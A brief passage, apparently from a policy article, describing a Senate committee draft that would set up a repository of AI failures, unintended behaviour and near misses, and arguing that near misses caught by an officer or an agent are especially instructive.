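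The Senate committee's draft would partly fill this gap with a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are the most valuable part because they include errors that were caught in time, and a staff could learn from them whether the officer or the agent caught the error.
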